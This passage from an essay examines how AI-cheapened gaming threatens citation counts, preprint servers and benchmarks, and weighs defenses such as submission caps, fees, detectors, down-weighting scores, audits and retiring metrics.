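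The evidence on dilution is mixed. ICLR's acceptance rate fell as submissions surged, as one would expect if reviewers were rejecting more weak papers, but the falling rate alone doesn't prove that the rejected papers were the weak ones.

False incrimination is the most speculative risk, since nobody has documented a case. People with short records would be the easiest targets, because a hundred false citations would make up more than half the total of a researcher with 90 genuine ones, but only about 1% of the total of someone with 10,000.

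A retreat to private measures may be the hardest effect to notice, because public numbers can stay the same. Richardson and colleagues list exclusion from scientists' personal trust networks among the informal ways that researchers already punish fraud. AI buyers can similarly test models on their own work, as Epoch AI did. A private test may be better than a public benchmark for a large company, but a public citation count may be the only evidence that a distant hiring committee sees about a researcher at a little-known university. If committees rely instead on recommendations from people they know, that researcher loses out even if nobody faked a citation in their field.

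## Defenses that institutions can use, and what each costs

An institution that wants people to keep relying on a public indicator can limit who adds entries, check the entries, change how it computes the score, or penalize people who cheat. Every defense can be evaded and also burdens honest people.

| Defense | Failure it addresses | Main way around it | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
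| Entry: identity checks | One operator poses as many people | Real people lend or sell their names | People without institutional ties |
| Entry: fees | Floods of cheap entries | Paying, if an entry earns more than the fee | Authors with little funding |
| Entry: submission limits | Floods of entries, overloaded reviewers | Taking turns to submit, adding a co-author | Newcomers, very productive groups |
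| Data: reference checks | Invented references | Citing real but irrelevant papers | Authors who cite work that databases don't cover |
| Data: provenance records | Entries with no real work or purchase behind them | Inventing the records too | People who kept no records |
| Scoring: caps and lower weights | Bought entries that favor a few people | Spreading the entries more thinly | Honest people in small fields |
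| Scoring: several measures | Gaming of a single number | Corrupting data that all the measures use | Institutions that must collect more data |
| Scoring: private or rotating tests | Leaked answers | Leaks and repeated attempts | Outsiders, who can't check the test |
| Consequences: audits | False entries that nobody has noticed | Fabricated evidence | Investigators, and honest people who must answer questions |
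| Consequences: penalties | Gaming that pays | New accounts | People wrongly accused, innocent co-authors |

### Limits on who can submit, and how much

arXiv is the largest site for preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. It isn't an indicator, but Google Scholar counts citations from the papers it hosts. Volunteer moderators screen submissions, which rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The latest month also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

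Gault (2026) describes how arXiv tightened its rules over the past year. It first restricted review articles and position papers in computer science. In January it began requiring all newcomers, even those with an academic email address, to get an endorsement from an established author. In May it announced one-year bans for careless use of AI, and in October it limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with at most three active at once.

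The October limit did not stop the growth. arXiv received a record 42,152 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, so the daily number rose by only about 1%. One month is also too little to judge the limit. Its aim is to stop a few authors from using up the moderators' time, and it could do that even while the total grows.

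The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. A citation mill could also spread its submissions across many accounts. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the pace of science depend on volunteers' time, when researchers with AI tools may really be producing more. Rejected papers also count toward the limit. Boboris presents the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

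The endorsement rule is harder on outsiders. Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council, told Jones (2026) that the rule was "mostly to try and discourage very junior, unskilled people." A junior researcher with a good paper but no contacts faces the same barrier. Martin Monperrus, who receives many requests for endorsement, first demands a verified LinkedIn profile. He is careful because a bad endorsement would reflect on him, but a stranger's access to arXiv now depends partly on each endorser's own rules.

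ICLR set two limits for its 2027 conference. Nobody may appear on more than 20 papers, and an author may submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to review. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the first limit in 2026, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The second limit affects more people, because about 40% of the papers without a qualified reviewer came from authors who had submitted several. ICLR concedes that this limit could hurt junior researchers with a backlog of good papers and established researchers from other fields. It could also tempt qualified reviewers to add their names to papers they did not work on, a practice known as "gift authorship."

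Despite these limits, the 2027 conference had more than twice as many papers under review as the 2026 one, though the increase might have been larger without the limits. In 2026, ICML instead treated an author's other submissions as prior work, so that someone who split one study into several similar papers couldn't present each as new.

Submission fees discourage people from submitting papers in bulk. Shan and colleagues report that the AI conference IJCAI adopted one for 2026, and suggest that such fees could pay reviewers. A fee of $100 per paper would add $200,000 to the cost of the 2,000 weak papers in the earlier example, which was about $30,000. The same fee might not stop a citation mill, because a paper containing 50 paid citations would bring in $150 at $3 per citation, the price in the WhatsApp advertisement that Richardson followed up. An unfunded student might also be unable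 to pay $100, an amount that would matter little to a company's research lab.

Shan and colleagues also propose that submission sites verify that each account belongs to a real person. This would make it harder for one operator to pose as many authors, but people who buy authorship would still pass the check because they are real people.

### Why most flagged entries can be innocent

Most of the entries a detector flags can be genuine, even if the detector seems accurate. Suppose 1% of 10,000 entries are false, and a detector catches 90% of the false ones but also flags 5% of the genuine ones. It would flag 90 false entries and 495 genuine ones.

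| | False | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| All entries | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged entries, about 15%, are false. A site that deleted every flagged entry would remove more than five genuine entries for each false one.

Catching every false entry would raise the share of flagged entries that are false only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the share of genuine entries that are wrongly flagged from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 65%. Searching where false entries are common also helps. If 20% of the entries were false, 82% of those flagged by the original detector would be false. The detector may therefore be useful on a group of papers with identical reference lists but do a lot of harm on an entire index.

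In 2026, the NeurIPS track for position papers required authors to write the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing. The organizers used a detector that had wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of human-written texts in audits. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one of the 969 papers. It flagged every passage in 273 of them (28.2%).

Most of those papers probably did contain AI text, but the organizers needed to know whether authors had gone beyond copy-editing, which the 0.1% figure doesn't measure. They therefore ran the detector again on shorter passages to locate AI text more precisely. The share of papers with at least 90% of their passages flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Some of that drop came from missed cases, since only seven of ten papers written by ChatGPT reached the 90% mark in the second test.

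The organizers also tested the detector on permitted edits and it flagged none, but they used only ten passages. A detector that wrongly flags a quarter of such passages would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten. For most of the rejected papers, at least 80% of the passages had to be flagged, so a few isolated errors would not have led to rejection.

In the end NeurIPS rejected 178 papers, normally without appeal. It gave authors a chance to defend another 123 with provenance records, in this case a version history showing the paper before and after they used AI. This is fairer than relying on the detector alone, but an honest author who kept no drafts can't use it. An agent that can write a paper could presumably also write plausible earlier drafts, so records are more convincing when a third party's system dates them.

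### What a reference check can catch

Checking whether a cited paper exists is much easier than judging who wrote a text. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that GPTZero, which sells detection software, also found more than 50 invented citations in papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Both NeurIPS and ICLR treat such citations as grounds for rejection.

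arXiv bans an author for a year only on "incontrovertible evidence," such as a reference to a nonexistent paper or a chatbot's note telling the author to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). The strict standard protects honest authors and leaves out most doubtful cases. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban, but warned in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that it may be impossible to police at scale.

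Authors can run the same check before they submit, but this does little harm, because an author who removes invented references to avoid a ban also keeps them out of the citation record. The check does little against citation mills, because the papers their customers want cited are real. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic AI search tools and found that the tools almost never invent one. The remaining problem is real papers cited for claims they don't support, which a person or program can find only by reading the papers.

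A reference check can also fail to find genuine sources. Books, old reports and journals in less common languages are often missing from large databases, so automatic rejection would most harm people who study the subjects those sources cover.

### Capping what one source can contribute

An index can keep every citation but limit how many count. If it counted at most five citations from any one paper to the same author, the scientist who received 45 citations from each of 45 papers would drop from 2,025 citations to 225. A mill would then need 405 papers instead of 45 to reach 2,025.

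If agents write papers almost for free and an open index accepts them all, posting 405 papers takes little more effort than posting 45. The cap works better with a submission limit. At two papers a month, one account would need almost 17 years to post 405 papers, compared with less than two years for 45. The mill could open more accounts, so identity checks would also help.

The cap would also lower the citation counts of some honest scientists, because a survey of a small field may legitimately cite the field's founder 20 times.

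### Giving a score less weight

A funder can also leave the data alone and rely on the score less. Frankel and Kartik show in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that this can make the score itself more informative. In the earlier example from their work, quality and gaming ability vary equally and are independent. The more weight *w* readers give the score, the more people game it:

score = quality + *w* × gaming ability

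Readers estimate a person's quality as *w* × score, with everything measured from the average. If both traits have a standard deviation of 1, the average squared error of these estimates is

error = (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴

The first part is what readers lose by underusing real differences in quality. The second is the gaming that gets into their estimates.

| Weight | How readers use the score | Correlation of score with quality | Error |
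|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | They ignore it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | They commit in advance to the best weight | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | They make the best use of the scores they see | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 1 | They take it at face value | 0.71 | 1.00 |

When readers give the scores a weight of 0.68, they are already using the available scores as well as they can, so lowering the weight slightly barely reduces the accuracy of their judgments. It also gives people less reason to game the scores, which makes the scores more accurate. Lowering the weight therefore helps readers overall until it reaches 0.59. At a weight of zero, readers ignore the scores entirely, even though nobody games them and they reflect quality perfectly.

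A promise to give a metric a fixed weight is hard to keep because once people game the metric less, its scores become more reliable and readers are tempted to trust them more. A national research funder could publish a fixed weight for citation counts and stick to it, and unlike a single hiring committee, it is large enough to affect how researchers behave. But its committees might officially follow the rule while still looking up citation counts privately.

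If AI agents widened the differences in how well people game a metric, the best weight to put on that metric would fall. If the standard deviation of gaming ability doubled, the best weight would fall from 0.59 to about 0.42. Honest researchers with high scores would then get less credit for them.

### Several measures, and measures that people can't predict

Using two measures helps if people have to game each one separately. When gaming varies as much as quality, a single score has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, and the average of two scores with unrelated gaming has a correlation of 0.82. If the same false citations raise both scores, the average is no better than either one. A citation mill can raise total citations, the h-index and a university ranking, so a committee that looks at all three may have less independent evidence than it thinks.

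Manheim also suggests choosing the measures at random, keeping them secret, or deciding on them afterward. Suppose that gaming one measure takes effort worth 5 points and gains an applicant 15 points if the committee uses that measure. If the committee picks one of five measures at random after applications close, the expected gain falls to 3 points, so gaming is no longer worthwhile. Manheim warns that these methods raise problems of fairness and transparency, since applicants don't know what the committee expects. Secrecy also favors applicants with a friend on the committee.

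AI benchmarks can keep their test questions private so that developers can't train models on the answers. This also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes, and a developer allowed many attempts can still learn from its results. Replacing the questions regularly limits both leaks and this kind of learning, but someone has to pay for new ones.

### When does a penalty deter?

Gaming stops paying when

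chance of being caught × penalty > gain − cost of gaming

Suppose false citations are worth $10,000 to a researcher. The table shows how large a penalty must be to deter the researcher from getting them, first if they cost $6,000 and then if AI agents reduce that cost to almost nothing.

| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed at a cost of $6,000 | Penalty needed at almost no cost |
|---|---|---|
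| 1% | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 10% | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $8,000 | $20,000 |

If people care only about the average result and keep the gain even when caught, cheaper gaming makes the penalty needed to deter it two and a half times as large. Institutions can't raise penalties indefinitely, since a university can dismiss someone only once and a platform can do no more to a fake account than delete it. Once penalties reach that limit, institutions have to catch more people.

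Punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence. If honest people have a 5% chance of a penalty and cheats have a 90% chance, cheating adds 85 percentage points to the risk. That difference shrinks if rivals can frame honest people or the detector often makes mistakes. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible for a paper. This gives them a reason to check one another's work, but it can also punish someone for a colleague's carelessness. arXiv exempts people listed as authors without their permission.

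Audits make manipulation more likely to be caught, and random audits also show how common false entries are. If investigators examine 400 randomly chosen entries and find four false ones, the best estimate is 1%, with a plausible range from about 0.3% to 2.5%. Counts of removed reviews or suppressed journals can't provide that estimate. But random audits are expensive, because 396 of the 400 investigations find nothing wrong.

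### Ostrom's principles and anonymous agents

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom identified eight features shared by most of the long-lasting commons she studied. Six translate fairly directly to public indicators:

| Principle | Example from an indicator or its data | Where anonymous agents cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around who may use the resource | arXiv's endorsement rule | One person can appear as many members |
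| Rules that fit local conditions | Clarivate compares journals within their own field | Agents can move to whichever site has the loosest rules |
| Users help to change the rules | Conferences consult their members | Fake members could flood a consultation |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | arXiv's moderators are researchers | Agents can add entries faster than volunteers can read them |
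| Penalties that start small and grow | Warnings before bans | A new account always looks like a first offender |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Appeals with a version history | Agents can file endless appeals |

The communities Ostrom studied relied heavily on people knowing one another. A fisher who took too much had to face the neighbors next season, so even a small fine served as a warning. An agent using an anonymous account is unknown to the others and can switch to a new account after a penalty. Graduated penalties therefore fail against anonymous agents unless the institution can connect the new account to the old one.

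An agent can remain unidentified if an identifiable person is responsible for what it does. arXiv, for example, holds authors responsible for their papers whatever tools they used. After a suspension, it may require an author to submit only work that has already passed peer review, and it typically lifts this restriction after three such papers. A year's ban is severe for a first offense by Ostrom's standards, but the author can eventually regain normal submission rights.

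Another of Ostrom's principles is that large systems should consist of smaller groups that govern themselves. CERN Courier reports that when a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave the collaboration to find the member responsible and decide on the main penalty. The collaboration can do this better than arXiv because it knows its members.

Most indicators, including the impact factor, do worse at letting users shape the rules. Even arXiv, which researchers largely run, went ahead with a requirement for English versions after more than 45 people had posted objections. Physics Today (2026) reports that arXiv's administrators called this record opposition.

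### Oversight that checks its own instruments

All these defenses can stop working as people adapt. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that new detection tools are easy to find but take a lot of work to test and install, given their "short useful lifetime."

In their 2026 proposal on AI evaluation in Issues in Science and Technology, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco start from the assumption that every benchmark will decay once developers optimize for it. They argue that institutions need to replace a benchmark that has decayed, but should also find out why it failed and whether their reasons for trusting it were sound.

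They therefore propose bodies whose main job is to evaluate the evaluations. Such a body would look for four warning signs:

- scores that suddenly reach the top of the scale
- shrinking differences between the best systems
- benchmark gains without matching gains in real use
- test material in the training data

Under one proposal, evaluators with different incentives would check one another's work, and each benchmark would expire unless someone showed that it still measured what it was supposed to. The proposal's analogy is the Hubble Space Telescope, which took blurred pictures because an instrument used to test its mirror was miscalibrated and nobody had made an effective independent check.

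The third sign is the most useful, because the other three can appear when a benchmark is too easy or when a leak has had little effect. But it requires measuring real use, which is difficult and expensive, and that is why people want benchmarks. Developers could also optimize for whatever the new body measures. The proposal allows for this by putting the monitoring itself under review, which leaves the question of who would pay for repeated checks.

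The same idea could apply to citation counts. Every few years, experts could rate 1,000 randomly chosen papers without seeing their citation counts. If the correlation between ratings and citations fell from 0.50 to 0.40, samples of that size would probably detect the drop. With three reviewers per paper and three hours per review, each round would take 9,000 hours, which is a lot for one university but little for a national funder. With an expiry date, institutions would have to do the check or stop using citation counts. The experts' ratings would also contain errors, so the correlation could fall because the reviewers had become less careful.

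### Repair the numbers or retire them?

Some reformers want institutions to stop using certain metrics rather than keep repairing them. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which journal editors and publishers began drafting in 2012, recommends against using journal metrics such as the impact factor to judge individual papers or researchers. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which grew out of a 2022 European agreement, commit to assess research mainly by qualitative judgment, with peer review at the center, and to abandon inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index.

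The case for ignoring impact factors in promotion decisions has two parts. First, an impact factor is a journal-wide average, and a few papers may have attracted most of the citations, so it was a poor guide to any one paper even before people gamed it. Second, most other defenses make gaming a number harder, whereas ignoring it removes the gain from tactics such as buying citations.

Nandita Quaderi of Clarivate, which owns a citation index, told China Science Daily that the most effective way to fight paper mills is to change how institutions evaluate research. She thinks the impact factor should be used only for journals, and recommends a profile of several indicators for researchers. She also recalls that evaluation systems adopted these numbers because Britain in the 1990s had more excellent projects than it could fund and needed a quick, affordable way to choose. Clarivate has a commercial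 interest in a solution that uses more of its data, and a profile can contain the same false citations as a single number. But the shortage of time she describes is real, since reading three papers by each of 200 candidates, at two hours a paper, takes 1,200 hours.

The main objection to judging without numbers is that it favors insiders. A committee that ignores citation counts may rely instead on the reputation of a candidate's university or on a letter from someone it knows. arXiv made a similar change on a small scale when it stopped accepting an academic email address as sufficient for newcomers and required a personal endorsement from an established author. This hurt newcomers at universities who didn't know such an author, and it didn't help people outside universities, who already needed an endorsement.

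Insiders also have an advantage when committees use citation counts. Well-known researchers attract citations more easily, members of citation rings cite one another, and some people can afford to buy citations. An unknown researcher with an honest count of 90 may lose whether a committee relies on counts or on its own judgment. Committees could reduce favoritism by reading selected papers without the authors' names, but that takes time and is hard in small fields, where people recognize one another's work.

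Frankel and Kartik's model supports a position between the two sides. With the numbers above, ignoring the score produces exactly as much error as taking it at face value, and more than three times as much as giving it a weight of 0.59. The model leaves out committees' other evidence and the wider damage from gaming, such as false medical findings, and including either would make retiring the score look better. The case for retirement is therefore stronger when a committee can read the work of a few remaining candidates than when it has a week to choose from hundreds of applications.

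The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots to choose among equally good proposals. Quaderi doesn't think this should be encouraged, but admits that ranking such proposals takes enormous effort and may not pick the right ones. A lottery removes the reason to inflate a score beyond the level needed to enter, but it makes reaching that level more valuable.

When a single university stops using citation counts, it protects its researchers only while they stay. A young scientist there may still apply for jobs at places that count citations, and so has nearly as much reason to collect them as before. Coalitions such as CoARA can reduce this problem by getting many employers and funders to change together, but only to the extent that their committees actually stop looking at the counts.
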